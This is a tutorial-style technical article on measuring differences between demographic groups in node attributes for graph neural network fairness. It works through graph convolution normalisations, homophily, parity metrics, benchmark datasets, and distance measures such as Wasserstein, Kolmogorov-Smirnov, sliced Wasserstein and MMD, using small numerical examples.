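# Measuring differences between demographic groups in graph node attributes, before and after graph convolution

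## Node attributes, demographic groups and graph convolution

Graph neural networks are machine-learning models that make predictions about the members of a network, such as the users of a social media site or the clients of a bank. They average each person's recorded values, such as income or age, with those of the person's neighbours in the network. They then use the averages to predict, for example, whether the person will repay a loan.

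If two demographic groups differ in their recorded values, or in whom they are connected to, their predictions may differ too. Researchers measure this risk in the data by comparing the distribution of a value, such as income, among women and among men. The distance between the two distributions is the attribute gap. The same distance computed after averaging over neighbours is the smoothed gap.

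### A lender's network as a graph

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins two nodes. Suppose a lender represents its six clients as nodes and draws an edge between any two who have sent each other money.

| Client | Group | Income (thousand euros) | Late payments | Linked to | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | woman | 20 | 2 | 2, 3 | 2 |
| 2 | woman | 30 | 1 | 1, 3 | 2 |
| 3 | woman | 40 | 0 | 1, 2, 4 | 3 |
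| 4 | man | 50 | 1 | 3, 5 | 2 |
| 5 | man | 60 | 0 | 4, 6 | 2 |
| 6 | man | 70 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

Income and late payments are node attributes, which many papers call features. The attribute matrix $X$ has one row per client and one column per attribute, so here it has six rows and two columns. The adjacency matrix $A$ records the edges. It has one row and one column per client, with a 1 where an edge joins the two clients and a 0 elsewhere. Client 3 shares edges with clients 1, 2 and 4, so row 3 of $A$ is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0). The sum of row $i$ is client $i$'s degree $d_i$, the number of edges it has.

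Gender is the sensitive attribute in this example, meaning the characteristic that defines the groups. Papers usually write $s_i = 0$ for members of one group and $s_i = 1$ for members of the other. Most use only two groups.

### One layer of graph convolution

The best-known graph neural network is the graph convolutional network of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. It consists of a few layers, and each layer computes

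$$H' = \sigma(P H W)$$

where $H$ is the matrix that enters the layer (for the first layer, $H = X$), $P$ holds the averaging weights, $W$ holds weights that the model learns in training, and $\sigma$ is a simple function that the layer applies to every entry.

*Label Efficient Semi-Supervised Learning via Graph Filtering* (2019) splits this into two steps. The first step, smoothing, computes $PH$, which replaces each client's values with a weighted combination of the neighbours' values, usually including the client's own. The second step multiplies the result by $W$ and applies $\sigma$.

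For client 3, a plain average over the client and the three neighbours gives a smoothed income of (20 + 30 + 40 + 50) / 4 = 35 and a smoothed number of late payments of (2 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 1. If training has set the weights to 0.1 for income and −2 for late payments, the second step gives 0.1 × 35 − 2 × 1 = 1.5. A common choice of $\sigma$ keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so 1.5 stays the same. A second layer repeats the procedure on these outputs, so the result also depends on clients two edges away.

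Only the second step involves training. $P$ depends only on the edges, and Kipf and Welling compute it once, before training starts, so an analyst can calculate a smoothed gap without a model. The two steps are less separate in graph attention networks, where the model also learns how much weight each neighbour gets.

### Four ways to set the weights

Papers differ in how they fill in $P$. Some divide by the client's own degree, others by a mix of both clients' degrees. Some also include the client's own value by adding an edge from every client to itself, which raises each degree by one. The table shows the four combinations applied to income.

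| Normalisation | Weight of neighbour $j$ for client $i$ | Client 3 | Client 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row-normalised, without the node itself | $1/d_i$ | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| Row-normalised, with the node itself | $1/(d_i+1)$ | 35.0 | 65.0 |
| Symmetric, without the node itself | $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$ | 40.8 | 42.4 |
| Symmetric, with the node itself | $1/\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}$ | 38.9 | 59.5 |

When the node itself is included, its own value gets the weight $1/(d_i+1)$ in both versions.

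Row-normalised weights always add up to one, so the result is an average and lies between the lowest and highest values that went into it. Symmetric weights do not always add up to one. For example, client 6 has a single neighbour, who earns 60, but the client's symmetric result is 42.4 when their own income is left out. The symmetric result depends on how many edges people have as well as on what they earn, so if one group has more edges than the other, that alone can shift its smoothed values.

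Kipf and Welling use the symmetric weights with the node itself included. They first derived a rule that added the node's full value to the symmetric combination of its neighbours, but dropped it because repeating it over many layers can make the numbers explode or vanish. *EDITS* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2022), whose measures of data bias are the main ones in this field, starts from the symmetric weights without the node itself and then mixes the node's own value back in with a separate weight.

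*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) prints the symmetric formula with self-edges added to $A$ but not to the degrees. Applied as printed, the formula gives client 6 a smoothed income of 112.4, more than anyone in the network earns. Without any self-edges, a client with no connections has degree zero, so the formula divides by zero. Some researchers remove such people from the data.

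### Why deleting the sensitive attribute is not enough

In the example, deleting the gender column does not avoid the problem, because a lender can still tell the gender of all six clients from their incomes. Every man earns more than 45 and every woman earns less. An attribute that stands in for another in this way is called a proxy.

Edges can also be proxies for group membership. Dai and Wang (2020) point out in *Say No to the Discrimination* that people in social networks tend to connect with others of their own group. Smoothing then averages each person's attributes mostly with those of their own group, so members of the same group end up with similar values. In their tests, a model given the attributes and a summary of each person's position in the network treated the groups less equally than a model given only the attributes.

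Sensitive homophily measures how strongly the edges follow the groups. It is the share of edges that join two members of the same group:

$$h = \frac{\text{number of edges with } s_i = s_j}{\text{number of edges}}$$

In the lender's network, five of the six edges join two women or two men, and the edge between clients 3 and 4 joins a woman and a man, so $h = 5/6 \approx 0.83$.

Homophily, the fraction of edges that fall within a group, is best judged against the fraction expected if edges formed independently of group. In a large network where a fraction $p$ of people belong to one group and the rest to another, that baseline is about $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 0.5 for equal groups and 0.82 for a 90/10 split. A homophily of 0.83 would therefore be striking in the first case and unremarkable in the second.

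### Two differences between groups in decisions

Attribute gaps matter mainly because they may lead to unequal decisions, for which there are two standard measures. Here, $\hat{y} = 1$ means a positive decision, such as granting a loan, and $y = 1$ means a positive true label, such as a client who repays.

The statistical parity difference compares the rates of positive decisions. If $a_g = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=g)$ is the share of group $g$ that receives a positive decision, then

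$$\Delta_{SP} = |a_0 - a_1|$$

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the lender approves 60 of the men and 45 of the women. The difference in approval rates is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15.

The equal opportunity difference makes the same comparison, but only among people whose true label is positive. If $t_g = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=g,\ y=1)$ is the share of those people in group $g$ who receive a positive decision, then

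$$\Delta_{EO} = |t_0 - t_1|$$

Suppose 70 of the men would repay and the lender approves 56 of them, while 50 of the women would repay and it approves 40 of them. Both rates are 0.8, so the difference is zero. The same 200 decisions are unequal by the first measure and equal by the second. Which measure matters more depends on whether one accepts the repayment labels as a fair basis for lending.

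Both formulas take an absolute value, so a published figure does not show which group fared worse. Both also depend on a cut-off, because a model usually outputs a probability rather than a decision. In *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks*, for example, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues (2026) treat a probability of 0.5 or above as a positive decision. For their theory, they compare the groups' probabilities instead, because decisions change abruptly at the cut-off.

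### The data sets

Seven data sets recur in this literature. The last two columns of the table give the sensitive homophily and the share of within-group edges expected if edges were independent of group. Both are calculated from edge and group counts. Dai and Wang published the counts for the first three data sets, and *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (Qian, Mao and colleagues, 2024) gives those for the last three.

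| Data set | Nodes | Sensitive attribute | Task: predict | Edges | Sensitive homophily | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 67,797 users | region | working field | friendships | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Pokec-n | 66,569 users | region | working field | friendships | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| NBA | 403 players | US or overseas | salary above median | Twitter relationships | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| UCSD34 | 4,132 students | gender | a specific major | Facebook friendships | not published | – |
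| German Credit | 1,000 bank clients | gender | good or bad credit risk | similarity | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Credit Defaulter | 30,000 card holders | age (25 and under, or over) | default on payment | similarity | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Recidivism | 18,876 defendants | race (Black or white) | bail or no bail | similarity | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The Pokec and NBA graphs are built from real social ties. Pokec is a Slovak social network, and Dai and Wang took two samples from an anonymised 2012 copy of it, each covering two major regions of a province. For the NBA graph, they combined player statistics from the 2016–17 season with the players' relationships on Twitter.

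UCSD34 is the Facebook network of the University of California San Diego. It belongs to a collection from when Facebook was open only to 100 US universities (*Multiscale mixing patterns in networks*, 2017). Gender shapes friendships only weakly in these networks. *Social Structure of Facebook Networks* (Traud, Mucha and Porter, 2011) reports gender assortativity of 0.058 at one university, 0.125 at another and slightly below zero at a third. Assortativity is 0 when edges are independent of a category and 1 when every edge joins nodes in the same category. With equal numbers of women and men, an assortativity of 0.125 corresponds to a sensitive homophily of about 0.56.

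**Edges built from similarity.** The other three data sets began as tables of records with no network. Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, turned them into graphs by linking people with similar records. They converted the distance between two records into a similarity of 1 / (1 + distance) and drew an edge where the similarity reached a set share of the maximum: 80% for German Credit, 70% for Credit Defaulter and 60% for Recidivism. For example, if the closest pair of clients in German Credit is 0.25 apart, the maximum similarity is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.64, so any two clients less than about 0.56 apart get an edge.

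Smoothed values in the NBA data depend on players' ties to one another, whereas those in German Credit depend on a rule that a researcher chose for connecting clients, who may never have met. Qian and colleagues call data sets like German Credit "semi-synthetic" and argue that their edges add little because they repeat information already in the attributes. They found that a model without edges often did as well or better on these data sets. The edges in Recidivism come from comparing records that included demographic information, but they are barely related to race.

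Anyone who works with these files should check three things first:

- **Self-edges.** Agarwal and colleagues count 22,242 edges in German Credit, Qian and colleagues 21,742. The difference is exactly half the number of clients, and the same holds for Credit Defaulter and Recidivism. The obvious explanation is that the original files already link each person to themselves, counted as half an edge. Adding self-edges again would then give each person's own value double weight.
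- **Version.** Dong and colleagues removed Pokec users with missing values, which left 7,659 nodes in Pokec-z and 6,185 in Pokec-n. Results on these cut-down graphs are not comparable with results on the full ones.
- **Sensitive attribute.** This is the analyst's choice. *FairSample* (2024) runs the Pokec graphs once with region and once with gender as the sensitive attribute. A gap or a homophily figure for one says nothing about the other.

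### Why measure before training

The two decision measures require a finished model, and changing the architecture or the cut-off changes their values on the same data. This dependence on the model is a problem because organisations use many kinds of graph neural network, and adapting a fairness correction to each one takes a lot of work. Dong and colleagues argue that if the bias is already in the data, it makes sense to measure and reduce it there once, before any model receives the data.

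The attribute gap and the smoothed gap can also be measured without the true labels, which are often scarce. Dai and Wang, for example, trained on 500 labelled users out of the 67,797 in Pokec-z. Comparing the two gaps helps to show whether a difference comes from the recorded values or from the edges. A lender could use this to decide whether to look first at what it records about its clients or at how it connects them.

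## Measuring the gap in a single attribute

Different measures of an attribute gap can give very different results for the same data. The two examples below each have four people in group A and four in group B, with incomes in thousands of euros.

| | Group A | Group B | Mean of A | Mean of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30, 40, 50, 80 | 35 | 50 |
| Second example | 40, 40, 60, 60 | 20, 50, 50, 80 | 50 | 50 |

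In the first example, group B earns more on average. In the second, the averages are equal, but group B includes both the poorest and the richest person.

### Comparing averages

The simplest measure is the difference in means, $\bar{x}_B - \bar{x}_A$. It has the same units as the attribute, and its sign shows which group has the higher mean. The difference is 15 thousand euros in the first example and zero in the second.

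A difference of 15 is large if people within each group earn nearly the same, and small if their incomes vary by hundreds. The standardised gap therefore divides the difference in means by the spread within the groups:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_B - \bar{x}_A}{\sqrt{\dfrac{(n_A-1)v_A + (n_B-1)v_B}{n_A+n_B-2}}}$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the group sizes and $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the variances, a measure of how far values lie from their group's mean. In the first example, the variances are 166.7 and 466.7, the spread is 17.8 and the standardised gap is 15 / 17.8 = 0.84.

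The Pearson correlation also has no units. With group A coded as 0 and group B as 1, the correlation between income and group is

$$r = \frac{(\bar{x}_B - \bar{x}_A)\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sigma}$$

where $p$ is the share of people who belong to group B and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the incomes together. In the first example, this gives 15 × 0.5 / 17.1 = 0.44. The result depends on the sizes of the groups as well as on their incomes. If group A had 36 people, nine at each of its four incomes, and group B still had four, the correlation would fall to 0.35 although neither group's distribution had changed.

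All three measures are zero in the second example because the means are equal. But a lender that required an income of at least 70 would accept a quarter of group B and nobody from group A. In *MAPPING*, Song and Palanisamy (2024) similarly criticise covariance, the unscaled form of the correlation, because a covariance of zero does not show that an attribute is independent of the group.

### Comparing whole distributions

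The other measures use every value, not only the mean. Two of them start from the cumulative curve $F_A(x)$, the share of group A with a value of $x$ or less. The curves for the first example are as follows.

| Income from | 20 to 30 | 30 to 40 | 40 to 50 | 50 to 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $F_A$ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| $F_B$ | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Difference | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

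The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest vertical difference between the curves:

$$KS = \max_x |F_A(x) - F_B(x)|$$

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 0.25 in both examples. It lies between 0 and 1 and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For a lender, it is the largest difference in pass rates that any single income cut-off could produce.

The statistic does not measure how far apart the incomes are. If the richest person in group B earned 800 instead of 80, the statistic would still be 0.25. Gibbs and Su (2002) note in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* that no increasing transformation of the values changes the statistic, because the heights of the curves depend only on the order of the values.

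Total variation compares the shares of each group that have exactly the same value:

$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P_A(x) - P_B(x)|$$

where $P_A(x)$ is the share of group A with value $x$. In the first example, the groups differ only at 20 and 80, so the result is ½ × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25. This means that one person in four would need a different income for the distributions to match. In the second example, the groups have no income in common, so total variation is 1, the highest possible value. Some authors leave out the factor of ½, as Gibbs and Su point out, and their figures are twice as large.

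Total variation treats 40 and 50 as no more alike than 40 and 4,000. If a bank records income to the cent, almost every value is unique, and total variation is close to 1 for any two groups. Analysts can avoid this by sorting incomes into bands, but the result then depends on the bands. In the second example, two bands divided at 45 give 0.25, while three bands (under 35, 35 to 65, and over 65) give 0.5.

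### Wasserstein-1 distance by sorting

The Wasserstein-1 distance is the least average distance that values must move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. It is also called the earthmover distance, after the work of reshaping one pile of earth into another. When the groups are the same size, there is a short method, which *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) gives as a formula:

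$$W_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |a_{(i)} - b_{(i)}|$$

Here $a_{(i)}$ and $b_{(i)}$ are the $i$-th smallest values in each group. The steps are:

- sort both groups from lowest to highest;
- pair the lowest with the lowest, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on;
- average the differences within the pairs.

In the first example, the differences are 10, 10, 10 and 30, so the distance is 60 / 4 = 15. In the second, they are 20, 10, 10 and 20, and the distance is again 15.

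Sorting works because crossed moves never reduce the total distance. Suppose one person moves from 20 to 50 and another from 40 to 30, a total distance of 40. If they swap destinations, they move from 20 to 30 and from 40 to 50, a total of 20.

More than one way of moving the values can give the smallest average distance. In the first example, the person on 20 could move to 80 while everyone else stays in place, and the average would still be 60 / 4 = 15. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) compares a case like this to shifting a row of books, where either every book moves one place or the first book moves to the far end. A distance of 15 can therefore mean that everyone differs a little or that a few people differ a lot.

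When the groups differ in size, an analyst repeats each value in a group the same number of times to make the two lists equally long. If group A had only two people, earning 20 and 40, its list would become 20, 20, 40, 40. The differences from group B in the first example would then be 10, 20, 10 and 40, and the distance would be 20. For groups of four and six, both lists would have twelve values.

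### The same distance as an area

For large groups, it is usually easier to use the cumulative curves, because the Wasserstein-1 distance is the area between them:

$$W_1 = \int |F_A(x) - F_B(x)|\,dx$$

The curves are flat between recorded values, so the area between them consists of rectangles. In the first example, the rectangles have a height of 0.25 and widths of 10, 10, 10 and 30, which gives 0.25 × 60 = 15. In the second example, the curves cross, but they are still 0.25 apart from 20 to 80, so the area is again 15.

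Sorting the values gives the same area, measured in horizontal strips. Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi (2015), in *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests*, describe the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance as a comparison of quantile functions. A quantile function gives the value at each rank, such as the income at or below which a quarter of the group falls.

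Two rules help when checking a calculation.

- The distance is never smaller than the difference in means, ignoring its sign. The two are equal when one curve never rises above the other, as in the first example, where every sorted pair has the higher income in group B. In the second example, some pairs favour A and others favour B. These differences cancel out in the means but not in the distance.
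- The distance is never larger than the range of the values multiplied by the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, as *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* proves. In both examples, this limit is 60 × 0.25 = 15, so the distance is as large as it can be.

Dividing the Wasserstein-1 distance by the attribute's range gives the average absolute difference between the two groups' pass rates over all cut-offs from the lowest value to the highest. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic gives the largest absolute difference at any cut-off.

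### How the measures react to one very high income

The table compares the six measures on both examples. The middle column repeats the first example with an income of 800 instead of 80.

| Measure | First example | First example with 800 | Second example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 15 | 195 | 0 |
| Standardised gap | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
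| Total variation | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Wasserstein-1 | 15 | 195 | 15 |

The single high income makes the difference in means thirteen times as large, but it increases the spread even more, so the standardised gap and the correlation fall. The Wasserstein-1 distance rises to 195, and almost all of that comes from one person.

Song and Palanisamy see this sensitivity to outliers as a reason to avoid the Wasserstein distance. They instead use distance covariance, which compares every pair of people to measure whether those with very different incomes also tend to belong to different groups. Dividing by the spread of both variables gives the distance correlation, which lies between 0 and 1. They report its square, which is 0.16 in the first example and 0.17 in the second, so it also detects a difference that comparing means would miss. However, it is harder to explain to a lender than a distance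 in euros, and it does not show which group earns more.

### Yes/no attributes and categories

For a yes/no attribute coded as 1 and 0, the Wasserstein-1 distance is the difference in proportions. Suppose 30% of group A and 60% of group B own their home. Between 0 and 1, the cumulative distribution curves are at 0.7 for group A and 0.4 for group B, the shares who do not own their home. The area between the curves is 0.3 high and 1 wide, so the distance is 0.3. The total variation distance, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic and the difference in means are also 0.3.

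The statistical parity difference is the same calculation with the lender's decision in place of the attribute.

Attributes such as occupation have categories with no natural order. If a data set codes farmers as 1, nurses as 2 and drivers as 3, the distance between a group of only farmers and a group of only drivers is 2. Swapping the codes for nurses and drivers would change it to 1. Total variation is a better choice for such attributes. *Computational Optimal Transport* shows that it is the optimal transport distance when all different categories are treated as equally far apart.

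The analyst can also turn each category into its own yes/no column. Suppose group A is 50% farmers, 30% nurses and 20% drivers, and group B is 20% farmers, 30% nurses and 50% drivers. The gaps in the three columns are 0.3, 0 and 0.3. Half their sum, 0.3, is the total variation distance between the groups.

### The effect of scaling

The Wasserstein-1 distance has the units of the attribute. For the lender's six clients in the previous section, the gap between women and men is 30 thousand euros for income and 0.67 for late payments. These figures do not show which gap is larger, and recording income in euros would turn the 30 into 30,000. Analysts therefore usually rescale attributes first. There are three common methods:

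- min-max normalisation subtracts the lowest value and divides by the range, so that all values lie between 0 and 1;
- z-scores subtract the mean of all the values and divide by their standard deviation;
- ranks replace each value by its position in the sorted list of everyone, here divided by the number of people.

Subtracting a constant does not change the distance, so the first two methods divide it by the range or the standard deviation. For the lender's clients, min-max normalisation gives 30 / 50 = 0.60 for income and 0.67 / 2 = 0.33 for late payments.

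The next table applies each method to the first income example. In the last column, each group has 1,000 people spread evenly over the same four incomes, and group B has one additional person with an income of 650, which could be a typing error for 65.

| Scaling | First example | With one income of 650 |
|---|---|---|
| None (thousand euros) | 15 | 15.6 |
| Min-max | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Z-scores | 0.88 | 0.71 |
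| Ranks | 0.22 | 0.22 |

One person out of 2,001 makes the min-max gap ten times smaller, even though the gap in euros grows slightly. The range has grown from 60 to 630, so everyone else's scaled incomes are now close together near zero. An analyst can limit the problem by checking for errors first, or by using the 1st and 99th percentiles instead of the lowest and highest values.

Z-scores are less sensitive, but they use the standard deviation of both groups combined, which grows with the gap between them. For example, if two groups are the same size and everyone within a group earns the same, the gap in z-scores is 2 whether the groups' incomes are 10,000 or 100,000 euros apart.

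Extreme values barely affect ranks, but ranks also leave out how much people earn. The person earning 80 could earn 8,000 without changing the result.

Taking logarithms is another option for attributes such as income, where a rise from 20 to 40 may matter as much as one from 50 to 100. With base-2 logarithms, the distance in the first example is 0.5, which means that typical incomes in group B are about 41% higher than in group A.

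Dong and colleagues apply the Wasserstein-1 distance to normalised attributes, but their formula does not specify how to normalise them. For German Credit, they report an average distance of 0.0063 across all attributes. This figure is hard to interpret on its own and is comparable only with figures that use the same scaling.

### What to report

For others to be able to compare a gap with their own, a report should give:

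- the Wasserstein-1 distance in the original units, together with the difference in means and its sign, because the distance does not show which group has the higher values;
- the scaled distance, the method of scaling and the numbers used for it, such as the lowest and highest value;
- the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which does not depend on units or scaling;
- the size of each group and the treatment of missing values.

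A write-up of the first example would read: "Each group has four people. Group B earns 15 thousand euros more on average. The Wasserstein-1 distance is 15 thousand euros, or 0.25 after min-max normalisation with limits of 20 and 80 thousand euros. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is 0.25."

To compare two versions of the same data, the analyst should scale both by the same numbers. Suppose a bank corrects its records, and the income gap falls from 15 to 12 while the range falls from 60 to 40. Dividing each gap by its own range gives 0.25 and 0.30, so the gap appears to have grown. Dividing both gaps by the original range of 60 gives 0.25 and 0.20.

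Gaps in two different attributes are harder to compare. A scaled gap of 0.60 in income is larger, relative to the attribute's range, than a scaled gap of 0.33 in late payments. But the smaller gap may matter more if the lender's model gives late payments more weight.

### Where the idea comes from

Dong and colleagues define attribute bias as any difference between the groups' distributions of an attribute. They note that earlier research on fairness also treats such differences as a sign of bias.

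*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) laid much of the groundwork. It starts from the principle that similar people should be treated similarly. A regulator or another public body would set a distance between any two people for a particular task, such as lending. Two applicants' probabilities of getting a loan could then differ by no more than the distance between them.

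The paper also examines when such a rule gives two groups similar outcomes. If no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest difference in outcome rates that such rules can produce equals the earthmover distance between the groups. Dwork and colleagues did not treat this distance as bias in itself. In one of their examples, most of a minority group has low credit scores, and they accept that better offers to people more able to repay can seem fair. They also argue that equal outcome rates do not guarantee fair treatment.

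In US law, a selection process can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if it does not use race or gender. A company may keep its algorithm secret, so Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, proposed testing the data it uses for bias. They predict each person's group from the other attributes and measure the balanced error rate, which is the average of the error rates in the two groups. A rate of 0.5 is no better than chance.

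With a single attribute, the balanced error rate follows from the measures above. The best rule based on one cut-off has an error rate of (1 − KS) / 2, which is 0.375 in both examples. In the first example, guessing "group B" for every income above 45 is wrong for one of the four people in A and two of the four in B. The best rule of any kind has an error rate of (1 − TV) / 2, which is zero in the second example because everyone who earns 40 or 60 belongs to group A.

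Feldman and colleagues also used the earthmover distance, to construct a common distribution as close as possible to those of all the groups. This required attributes with a natural order, so they removed unordered categorical attributes and scaled the rest to between 0 and 1. Dong and colleagues later used the distance itself to measure bias in network data.

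## Measuring the gap across all attributes together

German Credit has 27 attributes and the Pokec graphs have 59. An analyst who wants one figure for the whole data set can either combine the gaps of the separate attributes or compare the two groups' complete records. The two results can differ widely.

### The average gap

Dong and colleagues take the mean of the Wasserstein-1 distances over all the normalised attributes:

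$$b_{attr} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} W_1(X_m^0, X_m^1)$$

where $M$ is the number of attributes, and $X_m^0$ and $X_m^1$ are the normalised values of attribute $m$ in the two groups. For the lender's six clients, the gaps after min-max normalisation are 0.60 for income and 0.33 for late payments, so the average is 0.47.

The table gives the published averages. The last column multiplies each by the number of attributes. The Pokec rows refer to the cut-down versions.

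| Data set | Attributes | Average gap | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 59 | 0.00043 | 0.025 |
| Pokec-n | 59 | 0.00054 | 0.032 |
| UCSD34 | 7 | 0.00053 | 0.004 |
| German Credit | 27 | 0.00633 | 0.171 |
| Credit Defaulter | 13 | 0.00246 | 0.032 |
| Recidivism | 18 | 0.00095 | 0.017 |

An average difference as small as 0.00633 can include a large difference in one attribute, because the total of 0.171 could come from that one alone. If it were a yes/no column coded as 0 and 1, the groups would differ by 17 percentage points, for example 60% of men and 43% of women with a savings account. The average would be the same if all 27 attributes differed equally, by about 0.006 each.

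The average also depends on which columns the data set contains. If the lender added eight columns with no gap, its average would fall from 0.47 to 0.09, although income and late payments had not changed. Splitting a category into yes/no columns has a similar effect. The occupations in the previous section had gaps of 0.3, 0 and 0.3, an average of 0.2. Seven more columns for occupations that nobody holds would reduce that average to 0.06.

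The analyst should remove the sensitive attribute before calculating the average gap, because a gender column has a gap of 1 after min-max normalisation. In German Credit, that column alone would add 1/27 = 0.037 to the average, almost six times the published figure.

### Two attributes with no gap that reveal the group

Suppose a lender records whether clients own a home and whether they own a car.

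| Owns a home | Owns a car | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 50% | 0% |
| yes | yes | 50% | 0% |
| no | yes | 0% | 50% |
| yes | no | 0% | 50% |

In each group, half the clients own a home and half own a car. Every single-attribute measure is therefore zero for both columns, and so is the average gap. But the two columns together determine the group, since clients who own both or neither belong to A and clients who own only one belong to B.

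Dong and colleagues write in their appendix that if the distance is zero in every dimension, "there would be no clue to distinguish between the two groups". This is true of each attribute on its own, and of all the attributes together if they are independent of one another within each group. The attributes here are not independent in that way.

A graph neural network could use this clue. Ignoring smoothing, suppose one layer computes home minus car and car minus home, and sets negative results to zero. The two outputs sum to 0 for everyone in group A and to 1 for everyone in group B.

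Real data will seldom be this extreme, but two groups could have the same distribution of incomes and the same distribution of debts, while high earners hold the large debts in one group and low earners hold them in the other. A model that relies on the ratio of debt to income would then treat the groups differently.

### Wasserstein distance between complete records

The Wasserstein-1 distance extends to complete records. Each person is now a point with one coordinate per attribute, and the distance is the least average distance that the points of one group must move to match those of the other:

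$$W_1(A,B) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \pi_{ij}\,\lVert a_i - b_j \rVert$$

Here $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of group A that moves from record $a_i$ to record $b_j$. The shares must account for everyone in A and everyone in B. In the home and car example, each record in A is 1 away from each record in B, so the joint distance is 1.

The analyst must choose how to measure the distance between two records, usually as the straight-line distance or the sum of the absolute differences in each attribute. With the sum, the joint distance is at least the total of the single-attribute gaps, because any matching of the records also matches the values of each attribute. The difference between the joint distance and this total shows how much the separate comparisons miss. It is 1 for the home and car example and zero for the lender's six clients, where matching client 1 with 4, 2 with 5 and 3 with 6 gives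 a joint distance of 0.60 + 0.33 = 0.93.

Scaling matters more than before, because an attribute with a wide range dominates the distance between records.

Complete records have no single order, so sorting no longer works. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) gives the running time of the standard exact method as proportional to $n^3 \log n$ for $n$ records, so it takes more than eight times as long when the number of records doubles. The Sinkhorn algorithm gives an approximate answer in time proportional to $n^2$, but it still compares every record in one group with every record in the other. For the two regions in the full Pokec-z graph, that is about a billion pairs.

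Having many attributes is a bigger problem. The same book shows that with $d$ attributes, the error from using a sample of $n$ people may shrink only as $n^{-1/d}$. Halving the error can then take $2^d$ times as many people, which is 1,024 times for ten attributes and 134 million times for the 27 in German Credit.

### Sliced Wasserstein distance

The sliced Wasserstein distance avoids this by turning each record into a single number. The analyst draws a random set of weights $\theta$, scaled so that their squares add up to 1, and computes each person's weighted sum. Sorting then gives the ordinary Wasserstein-1 distance between the groups' sums. The sliced distance is the average over $L$ such draws:

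$$SW_1(A,B) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} W_1(\theta_l \cdot A,\ \theta_l \cdot B)$$

With weights of 0.6 for the home and 0.8 for the car, the weighted sums are 0 and 1.4 in group A, and 0.6 and 0.8 in group B. When the sums in each group are sorted and paired, both pairs differ by 0.6, so the distance is 0.6. The average distance over all possible weights is 0.37.

The average gap uses the same calculation but with only $M$ sets of weights, each giving a weight of 1 to one attribute and 0 to the others. In the example, the distance is zero only for these weights.

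*A User's Guide to Sampling Strategies for Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) gives the running time as $L n \log n$ for $L$ draws, which is feasible for all the data sets in this field. The error from the draws shrinks as $1/\sqrt{L}$, so halving it takes four times as many draws. According to *Sliced Wasserstein with Random-Path Projecting Directions* (2024), the error from having a finite sample of nodes does not grow with the number of attributes as it does for the full distance.

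However, a random weighted sum of many attributes gives little weight to any one of them. If group B's values were 0.17 higher on one of 27 attributes and otherwise identical to A's, the sliced distance would be only about 0.026. The max-sliced variant uses the weights that separate the groups most, and would give 0.17 here and 0.71 for the home and car example. Finding those weights requires a search, which in small groups will also pick up differences due to chance.

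### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) asks whether people resemble members of their own group more than members of the other group. It uses a kernel, a function $k$ that scores how similar two records are. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $k(x,y) = \exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared MMD is

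$$MMD^2 = \overline{k}(A,A) + \overline{k}(B,B) - 2\,\overline{k}(A,B)$$

where $\overline{k}$ is the average similarity between two people drawn from the groups in brackets. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) gives the general condition for this, which is that the kernel is "characteristic".

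In the home and car example with $\sigma = 1$, the average similarity is 0.684 within each group and 0.607 between them. The squared MMD is 2 × 0.684 − 2 × 0.607 = 0.155, and the MMD is 0.39.

These figures are for large groups. The usual sample estimate, given in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026), leaves out each person's similarity to themselves. If the lender had only one client with each of the four combinations, the estimate of the squared MMD would be −0.48, even though the groups do not overlap.

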